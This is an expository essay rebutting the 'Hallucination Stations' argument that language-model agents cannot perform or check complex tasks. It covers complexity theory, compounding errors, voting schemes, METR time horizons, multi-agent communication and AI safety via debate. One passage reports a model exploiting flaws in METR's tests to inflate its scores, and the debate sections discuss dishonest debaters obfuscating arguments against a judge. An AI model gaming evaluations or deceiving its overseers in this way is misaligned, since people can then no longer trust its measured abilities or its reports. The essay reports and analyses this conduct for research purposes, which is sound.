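The matrix example fails even by the paper's own formula. A prompt that asks for the product of two n×n matrices has to contain them, so N is at least 2n² and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is more than n³ for matrices of any size. Sikka and Sikka say that multiplication fails once the matrices' dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary, but vocabulary size doesn't affect how many steps the multiplication needs. For Llama, which has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, each such matrix would have more than 16 billion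 entries.

This doesn't show that one pass can do every cubic task, because its fixed depth still limits it. Following a ball under five cups through n shuffles takes only about n steps, far fewer than the operations available in a pass, but no single pass can do it for every n unless TC0 equals NC1. Total operations are the wrong measure of feasibility, because counting them makes some feasible tasks look impossible and some infeasible ones look easy.

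### Harder problems exist, but which ones?

The proof of Theorem 1 relies mainly on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In its usual modern form, the theorem shows that if one time limit exceeds another by more than a logarithmic factor, some yes-or-no problem can be solved within the longer limit but not the shorter one. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

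Its proof is another diagonal argument. A program D receives the text of a second program, runs that program on the same text for a limited time, and returns the opposite answer if that program finishes. So no program that always finishes within the limit can agree with D on every input. D itself takes somewhat longer to run than the programs it contradicts.

The theorem therefore guarantees that harder problems exist, but the one it constructs has no practical use. It doesn't establish that matrix multiplication, route planning or filing a tax return is among them. That would require proving a lower bound for the task itself, covering every possible method, and such bounds are rare. For example, a proof that the shortest route through a set of stops can't be found in polynomial time would settle P versus NP.

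Sikka and Sikka mostly skip this step by assuming that a task requires as much computation as one obvious method of doing it. A problem described in Aaronson (2026), *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, shows why this is risky. Given n men, n women and a list of who is willing to date whom, the problem is to decide whether everybody can have a willing partner. Trying all the pairings means checking n! possibilities, or about 2.4 × 10^18 for n = 20. The textbook method runs in polynomial time and takes at most around 8,000 steps for 20 couples.

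Even a correct statement about how running time grows can mislead about inputs of practical size. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 is far faster than exhaustive search on large enough inputs. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it performs exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

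### One token is not the whole answer

Sikka and Sikka correctly state that a model does a new calculation for each token it generates. They then compare the computation required for the whole task with the amount used to generate one token.

Complexity theorists don't appear to have published a reply, but a commenter called hwayne pointed out the paper's mistake in yonkeltron's thread *Hallucination Stations* on the programming forum Lobsters. The paper's reasoning would also imply that a processor can't sort a list, because a processor does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle and sorting takes more work than one cycle allows.

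If Llama-3.2-3B writes 10,000 tokens, it performs at least 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times the figure in the paper. The length of the prompt doesn't fix this total, since a prompt of 17 tokens can lead to an answer of ten tokens or ten thousand. As the theorems on chain of thought show, a transformer with suitable weights can solve any problem in P if it writes enough intermediate steps. (Hwayne goes further and says that enough predictions can solve any decidable problem. That is right if the system also has storage that can grow as needed.)

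In the string-listing example, the number of passes grows with the length of the answer. Two tokens can form 1,024 different strings of length ten, so a model that lists them all writes at least 10,240 tokens and runs at least that many passes. Sikka and Sikka are right that no language model could write out the list for large k, but no other machine could either. The same is true of this task in Xu and colleagues' table.

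They also claim that a model can't answer any "variant" of this task, such as how many strings there are. But the number of strings is n^k, and nobody has to list them to work it out. For two tokens and a length of 100, eight multiplications are enough:

2^100 = 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376

Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit. One reason they give is that each step still has the same bounded amount of computation, while carrying out a step correctly may need more. A model can usually avoid this problem by breaking a large step into smaller ones. Their other reason is that developers allow far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks need. This is a real constraint, and for the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle they cite, the full list of moves grows exponentially with the number of discs. But developers can raise the token budget,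 and its size isn't a consequence of the time-hierarchy theorem.

The paper also describes a prompt that tells the model to perform any task it likes involving X operations, where X is larger than the number the model will perform. A supercomputer with a deadline can likewise be given more operations than it can finish. The model can still answer truthfully by replying, "I can't do that many operations in one answer."

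### Checking a route

The claim about checking matters more in practice, because developers often have one agent review another's work. Sikka and Sikka argue that if a task takes more computation than an agent can perform, checking the answer does too, since checking is often harder than the task itself.

In the paper's example, the reviewer has to confirm that a claimed route through 20 cities is the shortest. The paper puts the number of candidate routes at about 10^17 (the exact number is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16). According to the paper, the reviewer must compare all of them if it can't use precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations.

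In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest route for a travelling salesperson without checking every possible route. Suppose the salesperson has left home, visited Paris and Rome, and arrived in Vienna. The best way to finish the trip doesn't depend on whether she went to Paris or Rome first, so the method keeps the shorter order and discards the other. It stores the shortest path for every set of visited cities and every possible current city, working from smaller sets to larger ones.

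By the usual estimate, the algorithm takes n²·2^n steps, which is about 4 × 10^8 for 20 cities. That is about 145 million times smaller than the number of routes, and a laptop can do it in seconds. It is also less than half a percent of the 109 billion operations that the paper reports for a single pass over 17 tokens. An agent doesn't need to perform these steps in its own network, because it can write the program and run it.

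Checking that a route is the shortest is no harder than finding the shortest route. A reviewer that can find a shortest route can check a claimed one by doing so and comparing the two lengths.

Often the reviewer has an easier question to answer. To check whether a delivery route is under 3,000 kilometres, for example, the reviewer only has to add up 20 distances. Hwayne also notes that NP-complete problems in general can be hard to solve even though proposed solutions are quick to check.

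Sikka and Sikka are right that certifying an optimum can be hard. The Held–Karp method still takes exponential time and would need about 3 × 10^18 steps for 50 cities. Researchers know of no kind of short proof that would certify the shortest route on every map, and most expect that none exists. But the difficulty is in the worst case. In 2009, David Applegate and colleagues published a certificate that a tour through 85,900 points was optimal.

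Another of their examples, checking software by examining all its possible states, is also a real difficulty. The number of states can double with every yes-or-no variable, so a program with 300 such variables may have about 2 × 10^90 states. Checking can indeed be much harder here than writing the program, since writing a program is quick if it doesn't have to be correct.

### Checking a matrix product

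Sikka and Sikka say that reliably checking the result of any task that takes n³ steps or more would "in general" need at least n³ steps as well. Matrix multiplication, their own example of a cubic task, is a counterexample, because Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way in the 1970s to check a product without recomputing it.

Suppose one agent multiplies two small matrices and reports the result C:

| A | B | Reported C | Correct product |
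|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 **51** | 43 **50** |

The reviewer picks a random column of 0s and 1s, say r = (1, 1). It then does the following:

1. Multiply B by r, which gives (11, 15).
2. Multiply A by that result, which gives (41, 93).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives (41, 94).

If C were the product of A and B, the last two results would match. They don't, so C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), the reviewer would have missed the error, because the 0 cancels out the second column. For any wrong matrix, a check with a random r misses the error at most half the time, so the chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million.

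Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds need about 60 million, compared with a billion for the school method.

The school method isn't the fastest way to multiply matrices, but for large enough matrices even the best possible method provably takes more operations than checking the product. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The best possible method therefore needs roughly n^2.25 arithmetic operations, far fewer than n³ but still more than the n² or so of Freivalds' test. Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a more powerful machine, widen this gap much further.

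A narrower claim about checking does hold. A reviewer that must answer "correct" or "incorrect" without first writing anything or running a program is subject to the same circuit bounds as any other model limited to a single pass.

### The headline and the author

In January 2026 Wired reported on the paper under the headline "The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up". Vishal Sikka, one of the paper's two authors, said in the article that components built around a language model can overcome its limits.

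This concedes most of what is at stake. Theorem 1 explicitly covers agents, but practical agents already have such components. The paper's discussion is also more cautious than the theorem. It says that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and it lists composite systems among the ways to reduce the problem. If two calls to two models can exceed the limit, it is hard to see why two calls to the same model couldn't. (Vishal Sikka works at Vianai Systems, and the paper cites the company's website as an example of a more rigorous approach. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it does suggest that he never meant to argue against agents as such.)

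### Proofs that a program can check

Ten months after the Wired article, AI systems were producing complex work that could be checked with Lean, a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program in Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before. The time this takes depends on the length of the proof, not on how long it took to find.

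Both of the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what a journal would normally demand. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's proof. An internal research model found the result, wrote a 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, which has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, but no human mathematician had checked the proof when the company released it.

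Three days earlier, Aaronson (2026) had reported on a much longer one in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens per line, writing the text alone would take about 174 million passes.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how much easier checking can be than finding. It states that any two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions. The mathematician Gil Kalai (not the Adam Kalai of the calibration proof) ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it, as he recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*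 (2026). The collaboration didn't settle the question, and OpenAI released a disproof on November 24, 2026. The optimisation researcher Huiberts hadn't looked at the argument when she wrote *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but she believed the result because it had a Lean certificate.

The disproof is itself an impossibility result about a narrowly defined algorithm. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems with many constraints, traditionally moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. If some polyhedra have only very long paths between certain corners, no version that moves this way can always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts points out that practical software doesn't follow this model, and that slightly perturbing the constraints provably avoids the obstacle. She adds that the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions,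 a figure she got from an AI model.

These proofs contradict the claim that systems built on language models can't carry out complex tasks or check the results, at least in mathematics. They are consistent with Theorem 1 if "language model" means a single pass through the model, since none of them was written in a single pass.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Someone still has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Szeider did this for the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem.

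Most of the jobs that Sikka and Sikka list for agents, such as booking travel, filing taxes and managing industrial equipment, have no formal statement for a program to check. If an agent books the wrong hotel because it misread the request, a proof checker will not detect the error. But the paper gives no lower bound for any of these jobs, and little suggests they need an enormous number of operations. A short program can compare all four million combinations of 200 outbound flights, 200 return flights and 100 hotels in a few seconds.

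## The argument that small errors doom long tasks

An agent that can afford every step of a long job may still get one of them wrong. In March 2023, at a debate at New York University, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token after another, as most language models do.) Suppose each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

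(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 4 times in 100,000.

The algebra is correct and doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. But it describes real models only if their errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. Experiments can test whether these conditions hold.

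### What the formula assumes

The argument depends less on errors being independent than it seems to. The chance that every step is right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. If none of these chances exceeds 1 − e, their product over n steps can't exceed (1 − e)^n, however the errors are related. If e is only an average error rate, correlation between errors can raise the success rate. For example, if 1% of runs are wrong at every step and the rest are flawless, the average error rate is 1%, but 99% of runs succeed at any length. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) wrongly states that positive correlations between errors can only reduce the success rate.

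Errors are more likely at some tokens than at others. A model can predict a closing bracket or the second half of a name with near certainty, while a few tokens determine which method a solution will use. A 1,000-token answer may contain only a dozen such tokens.

LeCun's conclusion depends mostly on errors being permanent. The AI-written Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson reported is about 174 million tokens long. For an even chance of writing that much without an error, the error rate per token, e, would have to be about 4 in a billion. The models far more likely made many errors and fixed the ones that the proof checker found.

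Even if all three assumptions hold, models are doomed only if e stops falling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to calculate the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s, if each step is right with probability p:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For s = 50%, an accuracy of 99% per step gives 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693 and 99.99% gives 6,931. The last improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

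### Voting on each step

Making several attempts at each step can lower the error rate without a better model. With three independent attempts and a majority vote, a step fails only if at least two attempts are wrong. If each attempt is wrong with probability e, this happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 0.03% when e is 1%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to about 74%. With five attempts per step, it is 99%.

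Voting works best when errors are independent across attempts, and it would correct nothing if every error recurred on every attempt. Suppose one step in 1,000, on average, produces the same wrong answer every time, and the other steps fail at random often enough to bring the overall error rate to 1%. Voting among three attempts per step then gets all 1,000 steps right only about 29% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise this above 37%.

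Some real errors seem to be random, while others recur on every attempt. The evaluation group METR runs each of its test tasks six times. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A majority vote could help only on the tasks with mixed results.

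### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published what became the best-known evidence that models break down on long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never with a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
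- **Checker jumping.** Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River crossing.** Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks world.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved nearly every Hanoi puzzle with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) and fell to about zero beyond that. Near the collapse, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although most had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

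The collapse is too sudden to come from errors compounding at a constant rate. At the same error rate per move, a model that solves 97% of five-disk puzzles would solve about 78% of eight-disk ones. Claude's first error also came earlier in the longer puzzle, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Randomness in choosing tokens wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the likeliest token, it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

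Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the study had scored models as failing river crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases but replied that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle is solvable in 11 moves.

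Lawsen also blamed limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 disks but not 13. The collapse came well before that limit, so Lawsen suggested that models chose to cut their lists short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistake in the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, usually came within about 100 moves. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list, but not the broken rules and repeated positions that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes in its account of the study.

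When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models tested nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test a model's own reasoning, which a program would bypass. That is a reasonable aim, but it means their results provide little evidence about agents that can write and run a program.

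### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues attribute the Apple results to poor execution rather than poor planning, because the models followed the right method for many moves before going wrong. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total.

Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models in this test, got the first turn right almost every time, yet its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which doesn't fit such a good start, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

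Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and part from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

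*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found a similar effect in multiplication. Models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately when the prompt supplied the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

This tendency can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it only begins after the first error. It matters for jobs that tolerate a few mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model in which earlier errors make the error rate grow by a factor of 1 + c at each step. With c at 0.02, a rate of 1% at the first step reaches 7% by the hundredth. (The paper doesn't estimate c for any real system.)

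Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors on later answers. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Deleting earlier turns from the context helped models that didn't reason.

Reasoning also let models handle many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result amounts to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add only about six numbers. Majority voting among parallel attempts helped only slightly.

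### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, without reasoning training or tools.

The model handled one move per call. The prompt contained a solution method, the current position and the previous move, but no other history that could distract the model. A standard method for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

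For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves, assuming independent errors.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect run, 1% error per attempt | Chance of a perfect run, 0.1% error per attempt |
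|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 10^4,577 | 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 | about 1 in 10^46 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The model's actual error rate was around 0.1%, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting is affordable because the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, almost every attempt would contain an error, so the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

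The errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded such answers. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Even with those answers discarded, one step took 18 rounds of voting. In a riskier job, a deadlock like that would be a good moment to stop and ask a person.

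*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the system as a form of redundancy, the principle that lets engineers send data reliably over noisy lines. The result shows that a system built on language models can complete a million-step task despite a persistent error rate. It is weaker evidence for Meyerson and colleagues' claim that no single agent can solve the puzzle, since one agent could do so by writing and running a short program.

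The approach may not carry over to tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps. It also requires the model to be more likely to give the right answer at each step than any particular wrong one. In the puzzle, the prompt supplied the method and every position had one correct next move. Ten sensible plans for a drug trial might all differ, so that none wins a vote, or they might share a flaw that nobody discovers for months.

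Meyerson and colleagues say it remains to be seen which tasks resist decomposition. They also tried letting agents vote on how to split up a problem, and got promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has well-known decompositions, so these results don't show whether agents can find new ones.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, because most jobs don't divide into equal steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each must be a connected piece of work, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task.

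*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In LeCun's formula, each doubling corresponds to halving the error rate per hour of work.

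The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

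Cheating can distort the measurements even more. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

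A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would also fail about half the tasks of that length. If errors occurred at a constant rate, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Models do worse where success is hard to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so a vote to choose among the designs could not have picked a good one.

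## What several agents can do that one cannot

Besides voting, agents can divide up a job, pass each other results and challenge each other's claims. None of this makes anything newly computable, since Qiao and colleagues needed only one agent with a loop and a memory to run any program. If n² agents each take n³ steps, one machine can do all their work in about n⁵ steps, which is still polynomial. A team of 2^n agents could test every setting of n yes/no variables at once, but 100 variables would require about 10^30 agents.

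A team can still add speed, storage and checking.

### Splitting the input

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied teams of w agents that divide a long input of N tokens equally. All the agents are copies of one hard-attention transformer. At each time step, an agent either writes a token for itself or sends one to another agent or to all of them, and it can receive at most one token. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

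A team of agents can't reduce the total number of steps by more than a constant factor, because a single agent can simulate the team by alternately writing an agent's name and that agent's next token. But the single agent needs a context window that holds the whole input. If each agent has a window of 256,000 tokens, 50 agents could read ten million tokens of documents by taking 200,000 each, but a single agent couldn't fit them all in its window.

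The table lists the resources that three kinds of task require, ignoring constant factors. "Time" is the length of the longest series of steps that must happen one after another.

| Task | Example | Total work | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Finding one fact in a pile of documents | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking | Following a ball under five cups through N shuffles | N | N/w + log w | w |
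| Chain of k lookups | Finding the boss of the friend of George (k = 2) | w·k | k | k |

In a recall task, each agent searches its own share of the text, and the one that finds the fact reports it. The team can read more than one agent could while sending almost no messages.

State tracking gets faster as well. Suppose four agents have to decide whether the string 11100100 contains an even or odd number of 1s:

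| Agent | Its bits | Its own result | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | even | sends "even" to agent 2 | |
| 2 | 10 | odd | combines them: odd | sends "odd" to agent 4 |
| 3 | 01 | odd | sends "odd" to agent 4 | |
| 4 | 00 | even | combines them: odd | combines them: even |

Agent 4 answers "even", which is right because the string has four 1s. The same scheme can track the cups. For a million shuffles, 1,000 agents would handle 1,000 each, then merge their results in about ten rounds. A million agents would finish much sooner but would send about a million messages.

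No team of this kind can do much better on parity. Amiri and colleagues proved that a single agent needs at least roughly N steps, and a team's total work can't fall below that, so w agents need at least about N/w steps each. Every agent also has to report its result, because any bit can change the answer.

Extra agents don't speed up a chain of lookups in the worst case. The manager must wait for one agent to report who George's friend is before it can ask for the friend's boss. If two agents hold alternate links of the chain, the number of messages between them must grow in proportion to k, the number of links. The total work increases, because every agent searches its facts at every step.

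Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that several agents can work faster than one only by exchanging more messages. If a fixed number of messages is enough no matter how finely the input is divided, a single agent could also solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

The tests of these schemes mainly used Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B, with ordinary software routing the messages. The parity strings had 16 to 512 bits. The lookup chains had 4 to 20 steps and used up to 500 facts, 20 per agent. For comparison, eight agents each saw the whole input and voted. The teams that split the input generally did better, and their lead grew as the problems got longer. Voting sometimes won on the shortest lookup chains and on recall from shorter lists. Raising the number of voters from 8 to 16 did not significantly improve results on any task.

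Dividing the work doesn't protect a team from its members' errors. For 256 bits in groups of four, the parity scheme uses 85 calls to the model, and the final answer is wrong whenever an odd number of calls fail. If each call fails independently with probability e, this happens with probability

(1 − (1 − 2e)^85)/2.

That is about 8% when e is 0.1%, and 41% when e is 1%.

### A weak judge and two strong debaters

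Agents can also check each other, contrary to the claim in *Hallucination Stations*. In theory, a checker can be far weaker than the machines it checks. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted machine of unlimited power. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that a polynomial-time judge can also decide these problems by watching two such machines argue.

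Deciding whether the first player can force a win at Reversi on a large board is a problem of this kind. Alice claims that the first player can, and Bob denies it. They play the game, and the judge checks the moves and counts the discs. If both play perfectly, the winner was right. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game with polynomially many moves and an easily checked result, so the theorem covers the whole class.

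Irving and colleagues also describe a game about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and she splits that half in the same way.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts for the halves |
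|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Wherever she hides the error, the game narrows it down to a single number. For a range up to 2^1000, the game takes 1,000 rounds, but the judge still only has to do addition and check whether one number is prime.

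The honest answer is much harder to produce. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^500 steps for this range. Their theorem allows for this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge follows the rules without error. Debate lets the judge decide more questions than it could alone only if PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved.

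Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. They say that debate between real models depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. However, the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, and the game was small enough for a search program to play well.

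### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that arises when debaters have limited power. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent knows it contains a flaw but can't find it.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. One of these claims is false, but to point to it, Bob would have to factor the number, and no fast method for that was publicly known in July 2026. The 2018 theorem doesn't expose this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and with that power Bob would win at once.

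*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Alice would then have to write a line for every possible factor, which she can't do. The honest side can win in polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and people have to judge only a fixed number of steps. If a model drafted a contract, for example, a human rater would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

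Someone still has to produce the full argument, which may be enormously long, but the judge needs to read very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little. Take a spreadsheet of a million yes/no cells, each a simple formula on two earlier cells. If Alice writes out every value and Bob disputes the result, the judge reads 23 bits:

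- 20 bits in which Bob names a cell that breaks its formula
- 1 bit for Alice's value in that cell
- 2 bits for the cell's inputs

If Alice's final answer is wrong, one of her cells must be the first wrong one. That cell's inputs are right, so its value doesn't match its formula, and Bob can point to it. The general theorem shows that a number of bits logarithmic in the size of the question is enough for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

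*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate that is meant to work without the full written argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice earns points only if she can say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

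If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can do little better than pick one at random. The claim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she uses the same kind of argument to support that claim, his next estimate is off by about a hundredth. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, and the theorem shows that Bob can ensure this with only moderately more computation than she uses.

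Using the word "moderately" assumes each claim splits into very few parts, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

Honest arguments also have to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't overturn the whole. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, the claim survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A long proof in which every step must hold is much more fragile, and for such arguments the theorem promises no saving over writing everything out. If an argument is too unstable, an honest Alice can lose although she is right. The protocol prefers this error to accepting a false claim. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 version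 fixes this.)

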